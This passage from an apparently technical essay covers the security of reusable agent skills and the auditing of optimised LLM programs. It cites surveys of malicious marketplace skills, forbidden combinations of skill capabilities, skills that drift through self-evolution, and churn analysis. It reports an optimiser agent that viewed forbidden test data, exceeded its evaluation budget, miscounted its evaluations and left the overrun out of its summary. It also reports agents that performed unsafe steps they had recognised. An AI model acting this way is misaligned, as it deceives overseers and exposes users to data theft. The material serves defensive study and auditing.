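Reuse also spreads a missed fault over the same runs. Suppose the review has a 2% chance of missing a fault, and such a fault does harm in one run out of 100. The expected number of harmful runs is

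10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

A company whose staff wrote 10,000 separate procedures, and reviewed each as well as it would a shared skill, would also expect two harmful runs, but these would be isolated mistakes. With one shared skill, there is a 98% chance of no harm and a 2% chance of about 100 harmful runs. A better review prevents more harm as the skill is used more. Halving the chance that the review misses a problem prevents one harmful run on average over 10,000 runs, and 100 over a million.

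This calculation assumes that later runs resemble the ones the reviewer had in mind, but an approval usually covers much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a user approves a description and whatever files she reads on the day she installs a skill, but her approval covers every later session and every action the skill might direct. It also covers text the author adds afterwards, because it applies to the skill's identity and not to a particular version. Under Metere's verification levels, a changed skill would count as a new artifact, so the old approval wouldn't cover it, but the Agent Skills standard doesn't require this.

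### Faults that the first review missed

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest early survey of public skills, gives an idea of how much a reviewer has to find. The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short skills and those whose files had disappeared. Their scanner matches known patterns in scripts and uses language-model classifiers on the text.

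It flagged 26.1% of the skills for at least one of 14 kinds of vulnerability. The most common were ways of sending data to outsiders (13.3% of skills) and ways of gaining more access than the skill's purpose requires (11.8%). Skills with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of a vulnerability compared with skills that had only instructions.

Liu and colleagues checked the scanner against hand-labelled skills. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable ones. If these rates held for the whole collection, about 7,000 of the 8,126 flagged skills were vulnerable, and the scanner missed about 1,500 others. A clean scan would then lower the chance that a skill is vulnerable from about 27% to roughly 6.5%, which is useful but doesn't justify running the skill thousands of times without further checks.

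In this survey, "vulnerability" covers careless code and patterns that could merely allow harm, such as downloading a package without specifying its version, as well as deliberate theft. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because testers legitimately use the same commands as attackers. Only 5.2% of all skills contained a pattern serious enough to suggest malicious intent. However, the survey left out 7,353 skills whose files had been deleted, and marketplaces may have deleted some of the worst.

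The number of flagged skills falls quickly when people examine and run them. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) started with 175,891 public skills, which a scanner and two rounds of language-model review reduced to 1,799 candidates, about 1%. Experts then read each skill in a sample of these, and trial runs in a sandbox checked that an agent could reach the risky step. The researchers kept 263 skills, of which 139 were malicious in any circumstances and 124 were dangerous only in some contexts. Because they were choosing good test cases, neither 1,799 nor 263 measures how common malicious skills are. Still, the drop shows why a scanner's flags shouldn't be read as a count of attacks.

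Scanners can also miss malicious instructions written in ordinary prose, because these may contain none of the code patterns that scanners detect.

Agents don't reliably catch the risks that a reviewer missed. Liu and colleagues gave 13 models ordinary tasks that involved the 263 risky skills. The safest combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, still acted unsafely in 17.1% of tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI did so in 52.9%. The rates differed less when they ran the same model in two harnesses. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, acted unsafely in 33.5% of tasks in Codex and 30.0% in Claude Code. Some agents recognised the danger and warned the user but carried out the unsafe step anyway.

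Agents are better at reviewing code for safety when they are told to do it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When instructed to assess safety first and refuse unsafe projects, the same model refused 69.0%, which would still let almost a third of the malicious projects through.

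The harm from a fault that a review misses depends on how widely the skill has spread. Li and colleagues cite a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Another, in July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, and stole access keys from developers' machines. These campaigns show how many times one unnoticed fault can repeat, but not how often reviews fail, because the major marketplaces require no security review.

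### Skills that are safe alone and unsafe together

A review can be entirely correct about each skill and still be wrong about the agent that uses them. Suppose a company forbids any skill that can both read private files and send data over the network. The expenses skill (A) reads files but can't use the network. A second skill (B) posts messages to a chat service but can't read files. Both pass:

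Cap(A) = {read files}

Cap(B) = {send data}

Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B) = {read files, send data}

An agent with both skills has the combination the company forbids. It can read a salary file with the first skill, hold the contents in its context window and post them with the second. Neither reviewer made a mistake, because each reviewed one skill and the rule is broken only when an agent has both.

Checking sets takes far more work than checking skills. A library of 100 skills contains

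100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could read the 100 skills in about 17 hours, but the pairs would take 825. Adding one more skill creates another 100 pairs to consider.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often this problem might arise among real skills. Their system, SkillReact, scanned 1,520 skills from the registry ClawHub for eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data and starting other programs, and checked the results against ten forbidden combinations. Of these skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, but SkillReact flagged 47,075 (22.25%) of the 211,575 pairs they form.

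Most of these flags were false alarms. The scanner searches for words as well as code, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can count as access to credentials. To estimate the real risk, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 flagged cases for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each case, and a person then decided whether both capabilities were real and the harm was plausible. After weighting for how common each combination was, 18.2% of the flagged cases met these criteria (95% interval: 11.3% to 27.4%). One person made all these decisions and could see the models' assessments first, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

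A pair can match several forbidden combinations, which makes the share of risky pairs harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of pairs are risky, assuming the surviving cases are spread evenly over the flagged pairs. At that rate, a library of 100 similar skills, all individually approved, would contain about 200 risky pairs.

### What the model adds to the risk

A risky pair of skills makes harm possible, but a model still has to carry it out, and models given the same skills and request can behave very differently. Wang and colleagues tested this with skills that together let an attacker download a program, save it and run it. They put the text of real skills in the prompt and asked models directly to perform all three steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued at least the download command in all 39 trials and the full sequence in 36. In a stricter rerun with nine trials per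 model, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

A model that complied might have done so without the skills, so Wang and colleagues also ran a control. They sent the same request to six models from other companies and changed only the skills in the prompt.

| Skills in the prompt | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
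| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| Risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, and the risky pair did not lead to more compliance than an unrelated pair. The models' tendency to comply with the request mattered more than the skills. It isn't clear why the skills lowered compliance. They may have made the models more cautious, or the extra text may have distracted them.

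In the trials with Claude models, the harness gave the agent a command line, which by itself can download, save and run a program. Removing both skills would not have removed that capability, so a reviewer has to review the harness's tools together with the skills. She also has to treat a change of model as a change to what she reviewed, since skills that were harmless with Sonnet might not be with Haiku.

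But the control doesn't refute the set argument. Every request in it was openly suspicious, while the argument also covers accidents, where a user asks for something harmless and the agent carries private data from one skill to another. The six models had no tools to run and only wrote replies, and the control didn't include Haiku. In a separate set of 27 trials, attackers' instructions hidden in other text never led to a forbidden tool call. So far, there is good evidence that approved skills often combine into forbidden sets of capabilities, but little evidence that the combinations themselves cause harm.

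### Skills that become unsafe in a later task

The third kind of failure occurs when an agent learns a skill from one task and applies it to another. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a developer saves changes to a project. A user asks for a hook that sends local settings files to a team server, and asks the agent to save it as the standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of a project, a request that would be safe without the saved skill. The agent follows the skill and writes a hook that sends out that person's settings, which may include passwords.

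Mao and colleagues built SkillMisevo-Bench to follow a skill through this whole process. It has 525 tasks in 25 episodes. In each episode, the agent works through three malicious tasks and three related benign ones, and repeats this pattern twice with new tasks. It updates its skills after every three tasks. The episode ends with three benign tasks in a new session. The researchers erase everything except the skill library between tasks, so any lasting change must come through the skills.

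They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for updating skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final benign tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with benign ones, the rate fell to 1.5%.

A few malicious tasks were enough to cause the problem. In a closer study of two combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after the first three and 41.3% after all nine. These two combinations had an unusually high rate to begin with, so the figures don't describe a typical agent. Mixing benign tasks into the same update didn't remove the danger, because the agent kept the unsafe step alongside the useful ones.

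A developer who judged the skills by performance would probably keep them, because learning raised the completion of benign tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations. It also raised the completion of malicious tasks in 17. A human reader might not object to the unsafe steps either. A language model rated how legitimate those steps looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and skills from one method, AutoSkill, averaged about 4 on all four agents.

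In this benchmark, an attacker supplies half of the tasks from which the agent learns. Shao and colleagues looked for similar failures without an attacker. They gave agents 25 pairs of related tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive with a file path designed to overwrite something important. Across eight models, a language-model judge found unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of the second tasks.

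For the fifth premise, the causes of the failures matter more than the total. In 34.5% of cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and a good review could have caught the fault. In another 31.0% the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check that the new situation required. Even a perfect review of the tool would therefore not have prevented nearly half of the failures. The experiment doesn't show how many of these were due to reuse, because the agents might have been just as careless with a new tool.

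One of their examples shows how a sound tool can become inadequate. An agent wrote a program to find personal information in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used it on medical records, and the program left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the program for use on customer data.

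Shao and colleagues also studied an optimised workflow, which is closer to a compiled language-model program. An optimiser called AFlow improved a coding workflow over 20 rounds. The finished version generated three answers and combined them in a final step. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the workflow looked harmless. The final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. Adding an instruction to consider safety in that step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

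### Libraries that drift

An agent that keeps revising its skills may move away from what a reviewer approved without making a large mistake. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes how this could happen. After each task, the agent proposes changes to its stored skills and keeps those that seem useful. A change that worked once may also let the skill do more, in more situations, than anyone approved. These extensions can accumulate if the agent repeatedly selects for usefulness.

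For example, the expenses skill might at first read only one folder. After it fails to find a receipt, it is revised to search the whole drive. After a colleague asks for a missing receipt, it is revised again to email other staff. Each revision solves a real problem, and a reviewer who saw only the latest change might accept it. Even with strict checks, small risks add up to a substantial one over many revisions. If each revision has a 1% chance of adding an unnoticed unsafe change, the chance of at least one in 50 revisions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

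Chen and colleagues suggest drift as a possible mechanism but did not measure it in skill libraries. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of stored experience. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise lessons from its earlier work over three rounds. With these lessons in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights hadn't changed.

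The change can also be sudden. In a 100-round customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60 and then became much less safe. The agent had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. If reviews had been scheduled for rounds 50 and 100, the first would have found little wrong and the second would have come about 40 rounds after the change.

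### Checking again at installation

The most direct reply to the set argument is to check the whole set whenever someone installs a skill. Wang and colleagues propose a program that combines the new skill's capabilities with those of the skills already installed. If the new skill completes a forbidden combination, the program warns the user or, for the most serious ones, blocks the installation. A second mode lists the pairs responsible. The check takes less than a millisecond, so the number of pairs is no longer an obstacle.

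The program uses the same scanner as SkillReact, so its alarms need the same caution. If only about one flagged case in five is real, users may soon ignore the warnings. The blocking mode also becomes less effective as the library grows, because it reacts only when a new skill completes a combination that the installed set didn't already have. Once a user has one skill that reads files and another that sends data, the program allows every later skill of either type without a warning. The list of pairs would still show the new risks, but someone would have to read it. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the check reduces harm.

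They also recommend isolating capabilities so that skills can't freely share data. The harness could ask for confirmation when information from a file-reading skill is about to reach an unrelated skill with network access. Another approach attaches permissions to the data and narrows them at each step, so a chain of skills can never gain more access than its parts had. Either method would limit harm even with a model that readily complies with requests, such as Haiku, but they didn't test this defense either.

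Isolation currently depends on the harness. Claude Code offers modes that restrict file and network access, but Li and colleagues note that users have to turn them on. They also found that Claude Code uses a skill's `allowed-tools` field, while Anthropic's software kit for building agents ignores it. A reviewer who relies on this field in one product can't assume it has any effect in another, even when the same company makes both.

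### Re-review, retirement and their cost

A re-review is most useful when something has changed, such as the skill's text, the model, the other skills or the kind of task. Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve, a system that reviews a skill when an agent writes or revises it. One language model rates the skill's risk and marks unsafe passages. A second model can delete or narrow these passages but can't add text. SafeEvolve also records the skill's origin and later results, prefers useful skills with low risk, and retires a skill once it has been involved in too many harmful runs.

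The table shows the OpenClaw agent's results in the new session, averaged over two methods for updating skills. SecureClaw is an existing tool that tightens OpenClaw's security with fixed rules. SafeEvolve-UP keeps a repaired skill only if it still works on a small set of benign tasks.

| Protection | Tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
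| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3% | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by about four-fifths, but the agent also completed 12.7 percentage points fewer of the benign tasks. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss. SecureClaw reduced harm almost as much, and the agent completed more tasks. Each percentage covers 150 runs, so harm rates of 4.0% and 4.7% are six and seven harmful runs. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that it left fewer unsafe skills in use, where they might have done harm in later sessions.

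Retiring skills is the closest equivalent in these experiments to letting approvals expire. Without retirement, agents loaded unsafe skills at twice the rate, but there were only two more harmful runs, and task completion rose by 20 points. A company that let approvals expire would probably face a similar trade-off, since it would lose useful procedures along with dangerous ones. Skills are also retired only after there is evidence of harm, which may be acceptable for a badly written file but is too late if a password has already been stolen.

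Simpler reminders at the moment of reuse help somewhat. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories of past work as references and to decide independently. When the agents had learned to chase good ratings, this reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. They also suggest having a language model recheck each reused tool in its new context, but they didn't test this.

When a skill is reviewed again, the review also has to cover its copies. Li and colleagues note that a skill removed from a marketplace can remain in other repositories and on users' machines. An agent may also have used it to write new skills. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful run can prove an attack works, whereas a repair has to cover every place from which the fault could return. They found little research on whether repairs reach the copies and the skills derived from them, or whether the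 fault reappears once the agent resumes learning.

### Safety tools that are themselves reused

Agents can accumulate safety checks as well as skills. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that does this. When EVOLVE encounters a new kind of risk, it writes a guardrail tool, a small program that examines an agent's planned actions. It merges the new tool with any related tools in its library, and an auditing model inspects the result before the system uses it.

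The audit was necessary because, with two of the models, more than 20% of the new guardrail tools had security flaws of their own, according to a language-model judge. Auditing reduced the share of risky tools from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for finance tasks with GPT-4o. A language model also did the auditing, so the auditor and the judge may have missed some of the same flaws.

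EVOLVE detected unsafe behaviour better than four other systems on all three benchmarks, but accumulating tools accounts for little of this advantage. In a test with the DeepSeek model, the full system had an F1 score of 0.91. The score fell only to 0.89 when Yang and colleagues removed the step that finds and merges earlier tools, but it fell to 0.64 when they replaced the search for new kinds of risk with a fixed list. The system reused old tools in more than half of its tasks on average, so here too a high rate of reuse did not mean that reuse contributed much.

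A library of guardrails also depends on the fifth premise. If an audited guardrail misses one way of sending out private data, every agent that relies on it has the same gap. A faulty guardrail may be worse than a faulty skill in this respect, because people are likely to check less carefully when they believe a tool is already checking for them.

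## How an optimised program is audited

An auditor compares the text and behaviour of the old and new versions of an optimised program to decide whether the new one should replace the old. This involves running benchmarks, reading the new prompts and code, and examining how the optimiser arrived at the new text. A benchmark run alone scores one version without explaining the score, and a code reviewer may never run the prompts and code.

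Suppose an optimiser adds the sentence about working out the year of an event to the `write_query` prompt, and accuracy on 49 test questions rises from 71.4% to 73.5%. This looks like a small improvement, and a code reviewer would probably approve the sentence. The auditor still has to find out which answers changed, determine whether the new sentence changed them, and check that the optimiser never saw the 49 questions.

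### The records an auditor needs

A developer who saves only the final prompt leaves an auditor with little to work on. A full audit needs these records:

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The compiled artifact and the version before it | Which instructions, demonstrations or lines of code the optimiser added, changed or deleted |
| The metric and any written feedback | Which behaviour earned a higher score, and which had no effect on it |
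| The data, sorted by use | Whether the test questions stayed hidden from the optimiser |
| The rejected candidates and their scores | How many attempts came before the winner, and whether a close rival had fewer side effects |
| The result for every item | Which answers changed between versions |
| The versions of the model, harness and skills | Whether a later rerun tests the same system |

The rejected candidates are worth reviewing, though they are easy to overlook because nobody will use them. The more of them there are, the more the winner's score may be due to luck. They may also include a prompt that scored one question lower but lacked the side effect that worries the auditor.

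*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps most of these records while a coding agent improves the prompts, tools and code of another agent. The software saves a snapshot, called a commit, in the version-control system Git each time the coding agent edits a file. A database stores the inputs, intermediate steps and scores of every evaluation. The software also keeps the versions of the programs the agent depends on fixed, so an auditor can rerun an old commit under similar conditions. The coding agent can't open the test data or run more evaluations than its budget allows.

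To see whether these barriers were necessary, Ursekar and colleagues also ran a coding agent without them. They asked Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, to improve an agent that answers difficult science questions. The prompt prohibited looking at the test questions and allowed at most eight evaluations on the training questions. While waiting for an evaluation, Claude Code printed a test question with the correct answer, supposedly to check the data format. It ran ten evaluations on the training questions but counted nine, because it had tested one version twice, and then argued that nine was within the limit of eight. Its final summary listed the original version and eight variations without mentioning that this exceeded the limit.

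A judge model flagged ten violations, but six were messages about the same overrun, and all ten came from only one run. The result is still a good reason for an auditor to check the logs instead of relying on the optimiser's summary.

The auditor also needs to know where the scores came from. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that false feedback can corrupt an optimiser and that the choice of metric affects how safe the resulting prompt is. An audit must therefore cover the pipeline as well as the prompt it produces. For the question-answering program, this includes checking who can change the answer key and the code that writes the feedback.

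### Comparing the text

An auditor first compares the old and new text line by line, including deletions. In the example, the comparison shows one added sentence, but optimisers often change much more at once. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), GPT-5 revised prompts that always had the same five sections. It changed an average of 4.3 sections in the first round and 1.3 in the second and third rounds. An auditor who has every version can therefore examine one large revision and then a few small ones, instead of all the changes at once.

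For an agent, the comparison covers code and tools as well as prompts. Ursekar and colleagues used commit histories to classify their coding agents' changes. They treated all the commits between one evaluation and the next as one attempted strategy, and had GPT-4.1 label each strategy as a change to prompts, tools, workflow or something else. After the first strategy, the coding agents tried prompt changes more than half the time. The variety of changes also fell sharply, perhaps because the coding agents went back to editing prompts when more ambitious changes failed.

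These labels can help an auditor decide where to start. A new tool may give an agent access it didn't have before, so it probably deserves attention before a reworded instruction. But a label describes only the kind of change, and a language model assigned it, so the auditor still has to read the text.

The size of a change can be misleading too. In one run, the coding agent added 81 lines to the other agent's code and prompt, and 294 lines of scripts for its own analysis that the other agent never used. A reviewer who spent equal time on each line would spend most of it on code that had no effect on the finished system.

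### One more correct answer, 17 changed results

The next step is to compare the results item by item. Let R be the number of recoveries, items that were wrong with the old version and are right with the new one. Let G be the number of regressions, which go from right to wrong. Then

net change = R − G

churn = R + G

In the example, the old program answered 35 of the 49 questions correctly and the new one answered 36. In the simplest case, this is one recovery and no regressions. Nine recoveries and eight regressions would give the same net gain, but the churn would be 17 questions, more than a third of the test.

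To decide which of the 17 matter for safety, the auditor has to read the answers. The table gives an invented set:

| Items | Result | What happened | Does it matter for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Recovered | The program looks up the year of an event and finds the right person | No, this is the intended improvement |
| 2 | Recovered | The old version also gets these right if it runs again | No, these are chance variation |
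| 1 | Recovered | Asked where last year's village lottery winner lives, the program finds her name and gives her home address | Yes |
| 4 | Regressed | The program gives a correct name in a longer form that the metric rejects | No, the metric needs fixing |
| 2 | Regressed | The program picks the wrong president for a year in which two held office | Not directly, but users get a wrong answer |
| 2 | Regressed | Asked for a medicine's maximum dose since a safety review, the program searches for the year of the review and gives an outdated, higher dose | Yes |

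Three of the 17 changes matter for safety, and one of them is a recovery. In that case, the answer key lists the lottery winner's address as correct, so the metric gives the program full marks for revealing it. An auditor who read only the regressions would miss this case.

Churn also misses some changes in behaviour because it depends on the metric. In this example, 27 questions are right with both versions and five are wrong with both. The new program might send the user's name to the search engine on some of the 27 and still answer correctly. On some of the five, it might invent an answer where the old version admitted that it found none. So the auditor should also read some of the items whose results stayed the same, especially those on sensitive topics.

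### How much churn optimisation causes

Mitra and Mahmud measured churn in nine combinations of benchmark and model. Besides AIME, IFBench and PUPA, they used six subjects from MMLU and a set of questions on whether a statement counts as hearsay under US rules of evidence. GPT-5 revised each prompt up to three times. From the second round, it received a report on which items had recovered or regressed after its last revision. The table gives results on test items withheld from GPT-5.

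| Benchmark | Model | Items | Recovered | Regressed | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
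| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 |

In five of the nine combinations, churn was at least five times the net change. The invented case with 17 changes reverses the gains and losses in the hearsay result for GPT-4o-mini, where accuracy fell by one item. The real gain of one item was with GPT-4.1 Mini, where 13 results changed. The original task instruction for GPT-4.1 Mini was a single sentence telling the model to decide whether the statement was hearsay. The optimised version was a six-step legal procedure. A lawyer could read and check it, but couldn't tell from it which six questions the model would now get wrong.

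The ratio of churn to net change can exaggerate the problem, because it becomes very large when the net change is close to zero. The share of items that changed is easier to interpret. It ranged from 6% on MMLU with GPT-4.1 Mini to 35% on the hearsay questions with GPT-4o-mini.

An auditor can also use the same counts to judge whether accuracy has really improved. If a new prompt were no better than the old one, each changed item would be equally likely to be a recovery or a regression. A split as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, and a split of 10 to 0 about 0.2%. The figure is above 10% for each of the other seven combinations. Accuracy rose in seven of the nine combinations, but the evidence of a real improvement is strong in only two, both with GPT-4.1 Mini.

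Some churn would occur even without a new prompt, because a model can give different answers to the same input. When Mitra and Mahmud tested an unchanged IFBench prompt twice on 42 items, one result changed. The optimised IFBench prompt for the same model changed ten results, so most of that churn probably came from the revision. However, one repeat is weak evidence, and they didn't report a similar check for the hearsay questions. An auditor should run the old version several times to see which items are unstable before attributing a change to the new prompt.

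Other optimisers might cause less churn. In this study, each round started from the previous revision, even if that revision had lowered the validation score, whereas GEPA discards a revision that doesn't improve on its parent on a small batch of tasks. Telling the optimiser about regressions may also help. In a small experiment on the hearsay questions, with five runs in each condition, the number of working items that changed per round averaged 3.1 when GPT-5 received the report on its last revision and 5.2 when it didn't. But accuracy on the test items fell by more than five points in both conditions.

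### Testing each change separately

Once the auditor knows which results changed, she can look for the cause by removing instructions one at a time and rerunning the test. Biddulph and Carroll removed whole groups of instructions to shorten or sanitise a prompt, but that is too coarse to explain a particular regression. If she deletes the sentence about the year and the program answers the medicine questions correctly again, that sentence caused the regression. Deleting it will probably also undo the improvement on the six history questions, so she may ask for a narrower sentence that applies only to historical events.

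This takes more runs than an ordinary benchmark test. If the optimised prompt has 12 instructions, the auditor needs the complete prompt and 12 shortened ones. With three runs on each of 49 questions, that is

13 × 49 × 3 = 1,911 rollouts

That is more than a quarter of GEPA's budget for HotpotQA. The method can also miss instructions that have the same effect. If two sentences each lead the program to give out addresses, deleting either one leaves the behaviour in place, so both look harmless. Testing all 66 pairs would take another 9,702 rollouts, so an auditor would test only the pairs that seem related.

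Changes to code can hide one another in the same way. Ursekar and colleagues had a coding agent improve another agent on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that involve working at a computer's command line. The original agent passed 27 tasks. In three separate runs, the coding agent made these changes:

| Run | Main changes | New passes | Regressions | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed a crash, shortened command output | 10 | 7 | 30 |
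| 2 | Fixed the same crash, rewrote the prompt, added a warning about repeated commands | 6 | 6 | 27 |
| 3 | Left the crash in place, shortened the prompt and tool descriptions | 12 | 6 | 33 |

In the second run, the total stayed at 27 although 12 results changed. The crash had affected 11 tasks, and the fix removed it from all of them, but only one of those tasks then passed, and the others failed for different reasons. If the developers had tested the fix separately from the new prompt, they might have been able to keep the fix and reject whatever caused the regressions.

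The original agent had passed three tasks that the optimised agent failed after all three runs. An auditor could add these tasks to a permanent list to check first after any change. The experiment doesn't show how often this would help, because each set-up had only one run and the coding agent optimised on the same 89 tasks used to measure the result.

### Scores the optimiser never saw

An auditor needs test items that were not used in the optimisation. In the 17 runs by Mitra and Mahmud that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation items, which GPT-5 had seen, and by 5.2 points on the test items. Three of these runs improved on validation but each got one fewer test item right.

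Leaked test items can make a much larger difference. In a separate trial on 64 hearsay questions, the program initially answered 44 correctly. Its score rose to 47 when the optimiser didn't see the questions, but to 61 when it used them as feedback. An auditor who looked only at the score would think 61 was an excellent result, and could discover the leak only from the record of which data were used for optimisation and which for testing.

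One quick check is to search the optimised prompt for text copied from the data. Mitra and Mahmud looked for any sequence of eight words that also appeared in the benchmark. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts, and the matches in the other three were only a common mathematical phrase or an answer template. The check can't detect a question that the optimiser has paraphrased.

New items aren't enough if the metric leaves out something important, so the auditor should also choose at least one measure that the optimiser wasn't trying to raise. Zhu and colleagues did this when they tracked sycophancy in the Ash chatbot. For the question-answering program, she could count how often a retrieved passage supports the answer, or how often a search query contains the user's personal details. It's best to choose these measures before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the ones that happen to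 favour the new version.

Testing an optimised program on a different kind of task can also reveal side effects. In one experiment by Ursekar and colleagues, a coding agent added a tool that checked answers in several steps. The improved agent correctly answered five more of 87 multi-step research questions, the kind of task it had practised on. On 45 short factual questions, it got eight fewer right because the extra checks interfered with simple look-ups.

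Testing for rare harms takes far more questions than an accuracy test usually has. If the program leaks personal details in none of 49 test questions, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 6%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 questions without a leak. A small test is more useful for rare harms if the auditor fills it with questions likely to cause them, such as questions about private people and medicines, but the test then no longer measures how often harm would occur in ordinary use.

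### Tracing a fault back to its source

Some faults appear only after people start using the program, and the auditor then has to work backwards from a bad output. In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for this at a US national laboratory. It processes the letters that the public sends when a federal agency reviews the environmental effects of a project, such as a solar farm plan. Agency experts normally read every letter and sort the concerns into categories.

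CommentNEPA, the language-model program, works in four steps. It summarises each letter, extracts the concerns with supporting quotes, assigns each concern to one or more categories, and summarises each category with references to the letters. The software records every prompt, input and output, and which outputs each later step used. If an expert finds a concern about groundwater under "wildlife", she can trace it back to the quote, the summary and the original letter, and see the prompt used at each step.

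Experts can also rate outputs, and the software traces each rating back to the prompt that produced the output. Since experts have time to rate only a few, a second module, the critic, rates many more. The expert ratings also train the critic. When an expert and the critic have both rated the same output, the critic's prompt receives the loss

(expert's loss − critic's loss)²

If the expert gives a summary a loss of 0.8 and the critic gives it 0.3, the critic's prompt receives a loss of 0.25. One expert rating therefore affects both the prompt used to write the summary and the prompt used to judge it.

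The software keeps several prompts for each step and chooses among them at random, favouring those with a low average loss Lᵢ. It uses prompt i with a probability proportional to

exp(−βLᵢ)

A larger β makes it favour the best prompts more strongly. It can also have a language model write a new prompt, and it assigns that option the average loss of the existing prompts. For example, with β = 5 and two prompts whose losses are 0.2 and 0.6, it would use the better prompt about 67% of the time, the worse one 9% of the time, and a new one 24% of the time. Two letters that arrive on the same day may therefore be processed with different prompts. An auditor who looks up the "current" prompt could easily read the wrong one, so she needs the record for the particular letter.

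The record should also include the exact metric, and a small demonstration in the paper shows why. Raab and colleagues had the system learn to count words with "rare letters" without specifying which letters were rare. The main text gives the hidden set as Q, W, X and Z, but the caption under the winning prompt gives it as J, X, Q and Z, the same letters the prompt lists. Without the scoring code, a reader can't tell whether the winning prompt had found the right letters.

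In a test on 1,616 letters from four past reviews, run without any expert feedback, about 74% of the sentences CommentNEPA quoted were also in the passages that experts had selected. But it quoted only 23% of the sentences in those passages, and it missed more in longer letters. It also found only half of the categories that experts had assigned to each letter. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts often marked long passages while the program looked for the most relevant quotes. Still, if the program never extracts a concern, an auditor has no output to trace the error from. To find omissions, an auditor has to start with a sample of the original letters and check what became of each concern.

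Raab and colleagues leave open whether expert feedback would improve the system, and whether experts could use the audit records without too much extra work. Neither they, nor Mitra and Mahmud, nor Ursekar and colleagues asked human reviewers to find planted faults, so their results show what the records contain but not how many more faults a person would catch with them.

For an agent with skills, the record must also show which skills took part in a run. Xia and colleagues distinguish this from an inventory, which lists only the skills that were available. A run record identifies each skill that took part and its version, and links it to the permission decisions and actions that followed. Suppose an agent with 40 installed skills gives a finance director a summary with wrong totals. From the inventory alone, an auditor could not rule out any of the 40. The run record might show that the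 agent loaded version 3 of the expenses skill, ran its script and never opened the other 39. The auditor would then know to examine that skill first, but she would have to rerun the task without it to show that it caused the error.

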